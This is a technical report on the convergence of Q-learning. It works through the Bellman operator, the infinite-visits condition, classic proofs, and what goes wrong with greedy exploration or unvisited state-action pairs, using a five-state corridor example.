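# Infinite exploration and the convergence of Q-learning

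## Markov decision processes and the Q-learning rule

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm with which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation and corrects one estimate after every step. A theorem guarantees that the estimates converge to the true values if the agent never stops trying every action in every situation. This report covers what that condition requires, what goes wrong without it, how an agent can satisfy it, how fast the agent then learns, and whether the condition can still hold when a human operator may interrupt the agent.

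Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he found his framework in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, a family of methods for calculating the best way to act when one already knows how the world works. He then asked what a small animal in such a world could learn, one step at a time, without that knowledge. In his view, reinforcement learning supplies only "half an algorithm", and the control of exploration is the other half.

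### States, actions and values

The standard model of the agent's world is the finite Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts: a finite set of states; a finite set of actions; the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward r(s, a); and a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A state and an action available in it form a state-action pair (s, a).

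Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, let the reward be random, with a mean that depends only on the state-action pair. In that case, r(s, a) is the mean reward.

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 35% of its value. Discounting also keeps the total finite. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

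A policy gives each action in each state a probability, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on one action. The value of a pair (s, a) under a policy is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. At least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state, and Q* denotes its action values. Several policies may be optimal, but Watkins and Dayan point out that the Q* values are unique. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities, by taking the action with the largest Q* value in each state.

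### The corridor

The corridor is a small example that can be solved by hand. It has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and two actions. "Right" gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent up one state, except in state 4, where it gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to state 0. "Left" gives a reward of 0.1 and returns the agent to state 0 from any state. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always goes left collects 0.1 at every step, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0. An agent that starts in state 0 and always goes right gets nothing for four steps, then a reward of 1 that counts 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and after the fifth step it is back where it began. If V is the value of this policy from state 0, then

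V = 0.6561 + 0.59049 V, so V = 0.6561/0.40951 ≈ 1.602.

The table below gives the value of each action when the agent goes right ever afterwards.

| State | Right | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.602 | 1.542 |
| 1 | 1.780 | 1.542 |
| 2 | 1.978 | 1.542 |
| 3 | 2.198 | 1.542 |
| 4 | 2.442 | 1.542 |

Going left always gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to state 0, so every entry in the left column is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.602 = 1.542. Going right has a higher value in every row, so always going right is optimal, as the Bellman equation below confirms, and these values are Q*.

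In state 0, the margin in favour of going right is only about 0.06, and for an agent that always goes left, going right once is worse. One step right from state 0 followed by left for ever is worth 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 the agent already gets. Going right is better only if the agent does it five times in a row.

### The Bellman operator

The Bellman operator T takes any table Q of action values and returns a new one:

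(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

Each new entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best old entries in the possible next states. Q* is the only table that T leaves unchanged, and Q* = TQ* is the Bellman optimality equation. The corridor table satisfies it. For example, the entry for right in state 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 2.442 = 2.198.

T is also a contraction. Take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let d be the largest difference between them at any pair. In any given state their maxima differ by at most d: if the best entry of Q₁ belongs to action b, then Q₂ has an entry for b that is at most d lower, so the maximum of Q₂ is at most d lower too, and the same holds with the tables swapped. Averaging over next states cannot make a difference larger than d. The rewards are the same on both sides and cancel. What remains is the factor γ in front of the average,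 and so

max |TQ₁ − TQ₂| ≤ γ max |Q₁ − Q₂|,

where both maxima run over all state-action pairs. This explains why no second table can satisfy the Bellman equation. Two such tables would have to differ by no more than γ times their own difference, which forces the difference to zero.

Someone who knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can therefore find Q* by applying T repeatedly, which is called value iteration. If the corridor's table starts with all zeros, the largest error is 2.442, for the action right in state 4. After one application of T, that entry is 1, every entry for left is 0.1, and the rest are still 0. The largest error is now 2.198, for right in state 3, which is exactly 0.9 times the previous largest error. Chen and colleagues bound the number of applications needed by 1/(1 − γ) times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the starting error to the acceptable error.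 For the corridor, 55 applications are enough to get within 0.01 of Q*. The bound contains no term for the number of states.

### The Q-learning update

An agent that does not know the rewards and probabilities cannot compute TQ. It only has its own steps. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

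The sum r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is the target, a new estimate of the pair's value. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, according to the current table. The error is the target minus the old entry. The step size α (alpha) sets how much of the error the update corrects, from none at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1, where the target replaces the old entry. If α is 1 at the first visit to a pair, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, the entry is the plain average of all the targets so far. Watkins and Dayan write the same rule as a weighted average, (1 − α) times the old entry plus α times the target.

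Averaged over the random reward and next state, the target for (s, a) equals (TQ)(s, a), where T is the Bellman operator. Each update therefore moves the entry, on average, towards the value that T would give it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Q-learning as a Monte Carlo approximation of the Bellman contraction, meaning one that uses random samples in place of exact averages. It also classes the algorithm as a case of the Robbins–Monro method, a statistical procedure for solving an equation from noisy readings.

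Q-learning differs from value iteration in two ways. First, its target is a single noisy sample, though a suitable step size can average out the noise over time. Second, each update changes only the entry for the state-action pair the agent has just visited, whereas value iteration updates every entry in every round. No choice of step size helps with this second difference, because an entry keeps its current value, correct or not, until the agent visits that pair.

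A few updates by hand show the rule at work in the corridor. Let α = 0.5 and let every entry start at 0.

1. In state 0 the agent goes left. It receives 0.1 and is in state 0 again, where the best entry is 0. The target is 0.1, so Q(0, left) becomes 0.05.
2. The agent now goes right five times. The first four moves pay 0 and lead to states whose entries are all 0, so nothing changes. The fifth, in state 4, pays 1 and leads to state 0, where the best entry is 0.05. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 1.045, and Q(4, right) becomes 0.5225.
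3. The agent makes a second lap to the right. When it moves from state 3 to state 4 the reward is 0, but the best entry in state 4 is now 0.5225. The target is 0.9 × 0.5225 ≈ 0.470, and Q(3, right) becomes about 0.235.

With each lap the effect of the reward reaches one state further back. Q(0, right) first rises above zero on the fifth lap, to about 0.021, and reaches about 0.075 on the sixth, passing the 0.05 stored for left. Until then the wrong action has the higher estimate in state 0, and the agent has to go right despite it. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins describes the same slow backward spread on a 500 by 500 grid.

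### Sarsa, and what off-policy means

Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning with a different target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, in s′. (Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning uses the largest entry for s′ whether or not the agent then takes that action. Suppose that in the third update above, the agent reaches state 4 and then explores by going left. Q-learning still raises Q(3, right) to 0.235, but Sarsa uses Q(4, left), which is 0, so Q(3, right) stays at 0.

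The behaviour policy is the rule that picks the agent's actions during learning, including exploratory ones. Sarsa is on-policy because it estimates the value of the behaviour policy, including the effects of exploration. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy while the agent may be following a different one.

Sarsa and Q-learning can estimate quite different values from the same steps. Suppose an agent in the corridor goes right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05 in every state. Sarsa estimates the value of going right in state 0 under this policy, which is about 1.408. Q-learning estimates 1.602, the value of going right in state 0 if the agent always went right afterward. The first value is lower because a step left sometimes sends the agent back before it reaches the reward.

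The literature does not use these terms uniformly. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) describe Q-learning as "with on-policy sampling" when the behaviour policy changes along with the estimates. The update still takes the maximum over actions, so their algorithm is off-policy in the sense used here.

### Choosing actions: epsilon-greedy and softmax

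The update rule does not determine which action to take. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest current value, but in the run above it would have kept going left in state 0 after its first step. Practitioners therefore add some randomness, most often in one of two ways.

An epsilon-greedy agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Every action therefore has probability at least ε/|A| in every state, where |A| is the number of actions. Such a lower bound is called an exploration floor. In the corridor with ε = 0.1, the floor is 0.05 and the greedy action has probability 0.95.

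Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, grades the probabilities by the values themselves:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The temperature τ (tau) is a positive number that controls how much differences between action values matter. In state 0 of the corridor, the true values are 1.602 for right and 1.542 for left. The agent goes right with probability 0.515 at τ = 1, 0.646 at τ = 0.1, and 0.998 at τ = 0.01. An epsilon-greedy agent ignores the size of these differences, so it tries a disastrous action as often as one that is nearly the best.

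Nanda and Chen's agent acts uniformly at random with probability ε and by softmax otherwise, so it chooses each action with probability at least ε/|A|, whatever the action values are. As the temperature goes to zero, softmax puts all its weight on the action with the highest value, and the mixture becomes epsilon-greedy if no actions tie for the highest value. They keep the temperature above zero because their proof needs action probabilities that change smoothly with the values, whereas a greedy choice can flip after an arbitrarily small update.

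Statements about what such an agent does in the long run use two terms from probability theory. An event happens "infinitely often" if, after any given step, it will happen again at some later step. Such an event can still become rare. For example, an agent that visits a state at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on visits it infinitely often, although the share of steps spent there shrinks to zero. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. A fair coin tossed forever will almost surely land heads infinitely often, because an endless run of tails is conceivable but has probability 0.

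## The infinite-visits condition and the convergence proof

In his thesis, Watkins outlined a proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to Q*, and Watkins and Dayan published a full proof in 1992. Two more general proofs followed within two years. All three full proofs rely on repeated visits to every state-action pair to gradually eliminate old errors in the table.

### The theorem

Let α_k(s, a) be the step size that the agent uses on its k-th visit to the pair (s, a). The theorem assumes that:

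1. there are finitely many states and actions, the discount factor γ is less than 1, and the agent keeps a separate entry for each pair;
2. no reward is larger in size than some fixed number;
3. every step size lies between 0 and 1, and for every pair the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … is infinite while the sum of the squares, α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + …, is finite;
4. with probability 1, the agent visits every pair infinitely often.

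Then, with probability 1, every entry Q(s, a) converges to Q*(s, a).

Watkins and Dayan leave the fourth assumption out of their formal statement but call it "the most important condition implicit in the convergence theorem". The requirement that each pair's step sizes sum to infinity already implies it, because each step size is at most 1 and finitely many visits would therefore give a finite sum. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, make the same remark about their modern version of the theorem. Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, list infinite visits as a separate condition, which is redundant but harmless.

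Visiting a pair infinitely often does not guarantee that its step sizes have an infinite sum, because they can shrink too fast. With the common choice α_k = 1/k, the two conditions hold or fail together, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit as long as the visits continue.

### What the step sizes have to do

Each visit multiplies the weight of everything already in the entry by (1 − α). After n visits, the starting value has the weight

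(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_n) ≤ exp(−(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_n)).

If the sum of the step sizes is infinite, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the starting value's influence on the estimate. If the sum is finite and no step size equals 1, some of that influence remains permanently.

The condition on the squares controls noise. Each target depends on a random reward and a random next state, so it varies around its mean, and a step size that never shrinks keeps passing a fixed fraction of that variation into the entry. With a constant α of 0.1, the entry's standard deviation settles at about 23% of a single target's, if the noise is independent from visit to visit. With α_k = 1/k, the entry is a plain average of the targets, and its standard deviation shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits.

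| Step size at the k-th visit | Sum | Sum of squares | Effect on the entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/k | infinite | 1.645 | forgets its start, noise averages out |
| 1/k^0.6 | infinite | 5.59 | the same |
| 0.1 | infinite | infinite | forgets its start, keeps fluctuating |
| 1/(k + 1)² | 0.645 | 0.082 | keeps half of its starting value for ever |

A step size of 1/k^p satisfies both conditions when 1/2 < p ≤ 1. The corridor from the previous section has fixed rewards and transitions, so there is no noise to average out. Q-learning would converge there with a constant step size of 0.5, provided the agent kept visiting all ten pairs.

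### Conditions that resemble infinite visits

**Giving every action positive probability** is not enough to guarantee infinite visits. Suppose that at step t, if the agent is in state 0 of the corridor, it goes right with probability 1/t². This probability is never zero, but the expected total number of times the agent goes right from state 0 is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.645. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the actual total is then finite with probability 1. From some step on, the agent therefore always goes left in state 0 and never sees the rest of the corridor again.

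A fixed exploration floor prevents this in any state the agent keeps returning to. It does not help with a state the agent can no longer reach, such as one it left through a one-way door. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, therefore assume that the process is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, assume the same. Watkins and Dayan's theorem does not include this assumption. The assumption is one way to ensure infinitely many visits, and a researcher whose simulator can start in any state does not need it.

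Positive probability is not necessary either. An agent in the corridor can follow a fixed sequence of actions: left; then right, left; then right, right, left; and so on up to four rights and a left, followed by five rights. These 20 steps cover all ten state-action pairs and return the agent to state 0, where it began. An agent that repeats the sequence forever satisfies the visiting condition, although one of the two actions has probability 0 at every step.

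Visiting every state-action pair at least once is not enough for convergence. One visit to each pair leaves most of the corridor's table wrong, because the effect of the reward in state 4 spreads back only one state per lap. Random rewards would add more error, because one sample is a poor estimate of the mean.

Lee and colleagues describe a related condition, cover time, that researchers use to derive a rate of convergence. Under this condition, the agent is expected to visit every state-action pair at least once within some fixed period. If this holds from any point the agent reaches, the agent visits every pair infinitely often and the average gap between visits is bounded, which is more than the convergence theorem requires.

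**Every pair has a positive long-run frequency.** This condition is also stronger than necessary. Lee and colleagues assume it in their analysis, where each step draws a pair at random and every pair has a positive probability d(s, a). If an agent visits some pair only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the pair's long-run frequency is zero, but the theorem still covers the agent if its step sizes for that pair are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) points out that one standard proof method, which replaces the noisy updates with a differential equation, would require well-defined average frequencies. He chose another method partly to avoid this requirement.

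For each state-action pair, the step sizes must have an infinite sum over the visits to that pair, not just over all time steps. Suppose the step size at step t is α = 1/t, and the agent visits a pair at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on. Over all steps, the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. Over the visits to this pair, the step sizes sum to only 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … ≈ 1.11. The first visit sets the pair's entry to its first target, and later visits multiply that target's weight by 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The product never falls below 0.89, so the first sample still has about 89% of the weight after infinitely many visits.

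The usual notation makes this easy to miss. Many papers write the condition as a sum of α_t(s, a) over all t, which is correct only if α_t(s, a) is defined to be zero whenever the agent is not visiting (s, a). Singh and colleagues state this convention explicitly, but Orseau and Armstrong do not include it in their list of assumptions. Taken literally, Orseau and Armstrong's conditions would allow the clock example, in which convergence fails. Their result is sound once the convention is added.

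### Three early proofs

Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each step gets a card listing the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The newest card is on top of the deck, and the bottom card holds the starting table. To take action a in state s, a player turns over cards from the top until one matches s and a, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting entry for (s, a), and the game ends.

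The best possible score in this game equals the entry in the Q-learning table. When the agent adds a card for (s, a), a player choosing that pair uses the new card with probability α and otherwise plays as if the card were not there. The value of the choice is therefore α times the new target plus (1 − α) times the old value, which is the Q-learning update. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real world, because the cards for each pair record rewards and next states in their true proportions. The optimal values of the game therefore approach those of the world.

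The proof needs infinitely many visits to each state-action pair so that the player becomes unlikely to reach the old cards. A player reaches the cards below a given level only if the coin lands tails on every matching card above it, and the probability of that is a product of factors (1 − α). If the agent keeps adding matching cards and their step sizes have an infinite sum, the product goes to zero. If the agent stops visiting the pair, none of the new cards match, and the player always reaches the same few old cards however tall the deck grows.

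Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, wanted a proof that did not depend on a construction specific to Q-learning. They connected the algorithm to stochastic approximation, the general theory behind the Robbins–Monro method. The existing theory did not handle errors measured by the largest entry in a table, so they extended it with a new convergence theorem. The theorem requires the rewards to have bounded variance, whereas Watkins and Dayan had required bounded rewards. It also covers TD(λ), a family of algorithms that predict the value of a fixed policy.

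Tsitsiklis independently reached a similar result by adapting a theory of parallel computation in which several processors update different entries at different times. His version allows the agent to use outdated entries in its targets, as long as it eventually discards each old value. He also extended the result for γ = 1, which Watkins and Dayan had sketched for processes in which every policy ends in an absorbing state. Tsitsiklis allowed policies that may never reach such a state, as long as continuing for ever has infinite expected cost. An example is finding the shortest route through a network, where a bad policy may never reach the destination.

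Tsitsiklis's most relevant addition is that his proof lets the choice of which state-action pair to visit depend on the whole past. In his reading, Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly treats the step sizes as fixed in advance, including the zeros for pairs the agent does not visit. That would exclude an ordinary agent, whose position at step 100 depends on random events in the first 99 steps and on the estimates it formed from them.

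### From the update to an error equation

The rest of the argument follows the approach that Jaakkola and colleagues share with Tsitsiklis. Let Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a) be the error of an entry, and let ‖Δ‖ be the largest error in the table, ignoring signs. Subtracting Q*(s, a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives

Δ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Δ(s, a) + α F, where F = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q*(s, a).

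F is the error of the target. It is the sum of its mean, given everything that happened up to the choice of the action, and a random remainder w whose mean is zero.

The mean of the target is (TQ)(s, a), where T is the Bellman operator, and Q*(s, a) equals (TQ*)(s, a). The mean of F is therefore the difference between TQ and TQ* at this pair. Since T is a contraction,

|mean of F| ≤ γ ‖Δ‖.

So the average target for any state-action pair is off by at most γ times the largest error in the table. This is why Q-learning works even though its targets are wrong.

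The factor depends on γ, which Orseau and Armstrong omit when they print the operator for Q-learning as the reward plus the expected maximum over the next state's entries. The correct operator, T from the previous section, multiplies that expected maximum by γ. Their update rule does include γ, so the omission is a slip. Without γ, Q-learning would usually have nothing to converge to. In the corridor, for example, going left in state 0 gives a reward of 0.1 and leads back to state 0. No finite value of Q(0, left) would work without discounting, because it would have to equal 0.1 plus the largest entry in state 0, which is at least Q(0, left).

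### The stochastic convergence lemma

Jaakkola and colleagues' theorem, which later papers use as a lemma, concerns any table of numbers that follows an equation of this kind. Δ converges to zero with probability 1 if:

- the table has finitely many entries;
- for each entry, the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite one;
- the mean of F, given the past, is never larger in size than γ‖Δ‖, for some γ below 1;
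- the variance of F, given the past, is at most C(1 + ‖Δ‖)² for some constant C.

Q-learning meets the condition on the mean by the contraction argument. It meets the condition on the variance because the target contains only a reward of bounded variance and one entry of the table. Singh and colleagues give a slightly more general version, in which the mean may exceed γ‖Δ‖ by an amount that converges to zero. They needed this allowance for Sarsa, whose target falls short of the maximum whenever the agent explores.

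To prove the lemma, one first separates the noise from the rest. For each pair, let W start at zero and follow the random part alone:

W ← (1 − α) W + α w at each visit to the pair.

W is a weighted average of past noise, and it converges to zero with probability 1. The infinite sum of step sizes makes old noise fade, and the finite sum of their squares limits how much new noise enters. W also converges to zero if it is restarted from zero at a later time, and a late enough restart keeps it below any chosen threshold from then on.

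The noise must have mean zero given the past, not just overall. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once and reports the result again and again, as +1 for heads or −1 for tails. Each report has an overall mean of zero, but the average of the reports is always +1 or −1. Regehr and Ayoub's version of the averaging theorem requires only the right overall mean, so its condition is too weak. Their conclusion still holds because, in a Markov decision process, the next state has the right distribution whatever happened before.

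### The argument by stages

After controlling the noise, Tsitsiklis shows that the largest error falls in stages. He first proves that it stays bounded, which is easy to see when the rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds R in size and no entry exceeds R/(1 − γ), then no target exceeds R + γR/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ). An update mixes an old entry with a target, so the new entry stays within the same limit. The errors therefore stay below some number D₀.

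We now choose ε > 0 small enough that γ(1 + 2ε) < 1 and set D_{k+1} = γ(1 + 2ε)D_k, so the bounds shrink to zero. We still have to show that if all the errors stay below D_k from some step onwards, they all stay below D_{k+1} from some later step onwards.

1. Wait until the noise is small. After enough steps, one can restart the noise average W for every pair and be sure that it stays below γεD_k in size.
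2. Give each pair an upper bound Y for the part of its error that does not come from the new noise. Y starts at D_k. At each visit to the pair the mean of the target's error is at most γD_k, so Y becomes (1 − α)Y + αγD_k.
3. Follow Y through further visits. Each of them multiplies the distance between Y and γD_k by (1 − α), which gives

   Y = γD_k + (1 − γ)D_k × (product of the factors 1 − α over the visits since the restart).

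4. The step sizes for the pair have an infinite sum, so the product goes to zero. After enough visits Y is at most γ(1 + ε)D_k. Adding the noise, the pair's error is at most γ(1 + 2ε)D_k, which is D_{k+1}.
5. Wait for the slowest pair. There are finitely many pairs, so there is a step by which all of them have reached the new bound, and the next stage begins.

Repeating the stages drives the largest error to zero, which proves the theorem.

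The argument fails at item 4 if the agent never visits some pair again after the restart, because the product is then empty and equals 1, so Y stays at D_k. With extra visits, the errors of other pairs may fall to about γD_k, but they cannot provably fall further because their targets may depend on the uncorrected entry. The next stage of the argument therefore never begins. Step sizes that depend on the overall time step cause a milder form of the same failure. For a pair that the agent visits at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the product levels off at 0.89. With γ = 0.9, the bound then falls from D_k to 0.989D_k and stays there.

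Watkins and Dayan write that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy in the general case under weaker conditions, so they reject the possibility of another proof that does not need infinite visits. The breakdown of the proof without those visits does not by itself rule out such a proof or show that learning fails.

### What the theorem leaves open to choice

The proof does not depend on the order of the visits. Watkins and Dayan note that a step need not begin in the state where the previous one ended. The visits may come from an agent moving through its environment, a simulator jumping between state-action pairs, or a person who takes over the controls for a while. The policy that chooses the actions may be good or bad, and it may change. Some pairs may receive a million times as many visits as others, and the gaps between visits to a pair may grow without limit.

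The rewards and next states must still come from the true process, and whoever chooses which entry to update must still do so before seeing the outcome. Tsitsiklis states the second restriction as a ban on anticipating noise that has not yet occurred. For example, suppose an action ends the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that updates the entry only when the reward is 1 will learn a value of 1 instead of the correct 0.5, even if it updates the entry infinitely often with suitable step sizes.

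Replaying a fixed record of past steps does not count as visiting either. Watkins and Dayan consider an agent that stores its past steps and repeatedly reuses each of them. They find that it converges to the optimal values for the sample it observed, which may differ from those of the real process. For example, if an action gave a reward of 1 on two of the three occasions in the record and 0 on the other, the agent's estimate will converge to 2/3 as it replays them.

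### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The proof guarantees that each stage ends, but it does not limit how long the agent takes to return to the slowest pair. Even with a known visiting pattern, the number of visits needed depends heavily on the step sizes. In the corridor with all entries starting at 0, the largest error is 2.442. Each stage multiplies the bound by 0.918, so it takes 65 stages to bring the bound below ε = 0.01. To end a stage, the product of the factors (1 − α) must fall to 0.09. With a constant step size of 0.5, which is safe because the corridor has no noise, four visits to each pair are enough to end a stage, so 260 visits per pair are enough in total. With α_k = 1/k, the product from visit m to visit n is m/n, so the total number of visits has to grow elevenfold in every stage, and after 65 stages it has more than 60 digits.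 These counts are upper limits from a crude argument, but the theorem does not distinguish between the two agents at all.

Tsitsiklis left open the question of how fast Q-learning converges. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* later gave an upper bound for the long run. Chen and colleagues point out that the early analyses hold the problem size fixed while the number of samples goes to infinity, so they offer little guidance on how much data a large problem needs.

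The theorem also gives no rule for when the agent should stop. With probability 1, the greedy action is optimal in every state after some finite step. In the corridor, this is certain once every entry is within 0.03 of its true value, because the values of right and left in state 0 differ by about 0.06. But the step at which this happens varies from run to run, and the agent cannot recognise it because it would need to know Q* to measure its errors.

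Finally, the theorem covers the convergence of the table, not the rewards the agent collects while learning. An agent that chooses its actions in the corridor by tossing a fair coin visits every state-action pair infinitely often, so its table converges to Q* under suitable step sizes. But it earns only about 0.066 per step on average, however long it runs. An agent that always goes right earns 0.2 per step, and one that always goes left earns 0.1, even though it learns nothing about the far end.

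## What happens when a pair stops being visited

A purely greedy agent whose table starts at 0 gets stuck in the corridor if its first step in state 0 is to the left. Q(0, left) becomes positive while Q(0, right) is still 0, so the agent keeps going left and never updates Q(0, right).

The first choice is a tie, so the rule for breaking ties decides what this agent learns. If ties go to the right, the agent goes right on every lap and acts optimally without ever having tried left. If it breaks ties by tossing a fair coin, it has to get "right" 15 times in a row: once in state 4, twice in state 3, and so on up to five times in state 0, because the effect of the reward spreads back only one state per lap. The probability of that is 1 in 32,768. A single "left" makes the entry for left positive in that state while the entry for right is still 0, and the agent never goes right from there again.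 It can end up worse off than if it always went left, which is worth 1.0. If it goes right in state 0 and left in state 1 forever, it earns 0.1 on every second step, which is worth 0.474.

Nanda and Chen saw a similar contrast when they simulated another process. Q-learning converged with an epsilon-greedy policy at ε = 0.1, but not with a purely greedy one.

### A single missing pair

An agent can also explore almost every pair and still fail. Suppose it visits nine of the corridor's ten pairs infinitely often but never goes right in state 4, so that pair's entry stays at 0. The other entries converge to the values below.

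| State | Right, learned | Right, Q* | Left, learned | Left, Q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.602 | 1.0 | 1.542 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.780 | 1.0 | 1.542 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.978 | 1.0 | 1.542 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.198 | 1.0 | 1.542 |
| 4 | 0 (never updated) | 2.442 | 1.0 | 1.542 |

The learned values are consistent with one another. Going left is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.0, and going right from any of states 0 to 3 is worth 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. At each of the nine visited pairs, the update target equals the table entry, so more visits change nothing and give the agent no sign that its table is wrong. Its greedy policy is to go left everywhere.

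A few late visits to the missing pair are not enough to correct the table. The target for that pair is 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9, so with a step size of 0.1 its entry after n visits is 1.9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The entry is 0.99 after seven visits and 1.08 after eight. Until it passes 1.0, left still has the highest value in the table for state 4, and no other entry changes. Even if all the other entries settle between these visits, right becomes the greedy action in state 0 only after the sixteenth visit.

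### The limit with frozen values

The same thing happens in any finite process. Let N be the set of pairs that the agent visits only finitely often, and let c(s, a) be the value at which the entry for such a pair stops. With suitable step sizes, the table converges to the only solution of

Q(s, a) = (TQ)(s, a) for pairs outside N,
Q(s, a) = c(s, a) for pairs in N,

where T is the Bellman operator. These are the optimal values of an altered process, in which taking a neglected action ends the run and pays c(s, a) at once.

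The proof uses the same argument as the full theorem, but replaces T with an operator that applies T to the entries outside N and returns c for those in N. This operator is a contraction because T is one and the values it returns for N are the same for every table. It therefore has a single fixed point, and the stochastic convergence lemma applies with that fixed point in place of Q*.

The proof cannot use knowledge of which visit to a pair is the last, because that depends on the future. It therefore fixes a step n and a set N of pairs in advance and keeps a second table that skips every update to N after step n. The lemma applies to this second table, and the two tables stay the same if the agent makes no visits to N after step n. There are only countably many choices of n and N, so with probability 1 the conclusion holds for all of them together.

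Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, state a version of this result for learning from a fixed record of past steps. In their altered process, a pair absent from the record leads to an extra end state and gives a reward equal to the starting value of its entry. The other pairs lead to next states with the frequencies found in the record, which may differ from the true probabilities. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same construction and notes that reweighting the recorded steps cannot make up for missing pairs.

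The effect of freezing an entry depends on its value. If Q(4, right) stopped at 2.442, the rest of the corridor's table would converge to Q*. If it stopped at 5, the estimate for going right in state 0 would be 0.6561 × 5 ≈ 3.28, far too high. But a greedy agent with that table would walk to state 4 and go right, which would lower the entry. A greedy agent can therefore neglect an action for ever because its value is too low, but not an action that looks best in a state the agent keeps returning to.

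An agent that does not control its own actions loses this protection. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on the same million steps from a simulated hopping robot. One agent chose the actions, and the other only learned from the results. The second performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Both agents used neural networks, which also estimate the values of untried actions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of frozen entries in a table. The result is consistent with the explanation that an agent needs to test its own overestimates.

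### Greedy lock-in with random rewards

When rewards are random, a greedy agent can fail even if it first tries every option. One example is a bandit, a problem with a single state, with γ set to 0. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The agent tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far, choosing B if they tie.

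The agent permanently drops B once B has returned 0 more often than 1, because B's average is then below 0.5 and only further visits could raise it. By the standard gambler's ruin formula, the probability that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so the greedy agent is twice as likely to end up with the worse option as with the better one.

The argument extends to two options that both pay random rewards, provided that B's rewards sometimes fall below A's mean. With positive probability, B's early rewards pull its average below some level lower than A's mean. A's average converges to its mean, so with positive probability it stays above that level forever. Since the two options' rewards are independent, there is a positive probability that both happen in the same run, in which case the agent never returns to B.

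Researchers usually measure the damage by regret, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes as the loss from using a learning policy instead of an optimal one from the outset. A locked-in agent loses the same amount at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to time. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy agent misses the best option with probability at least 0.01, which is enough to make its expected regret linear. The same paper shows that greedy choice can work well when there are very many options, because an agent that drops good options by accident is still likely to keep one that is nearly as good.

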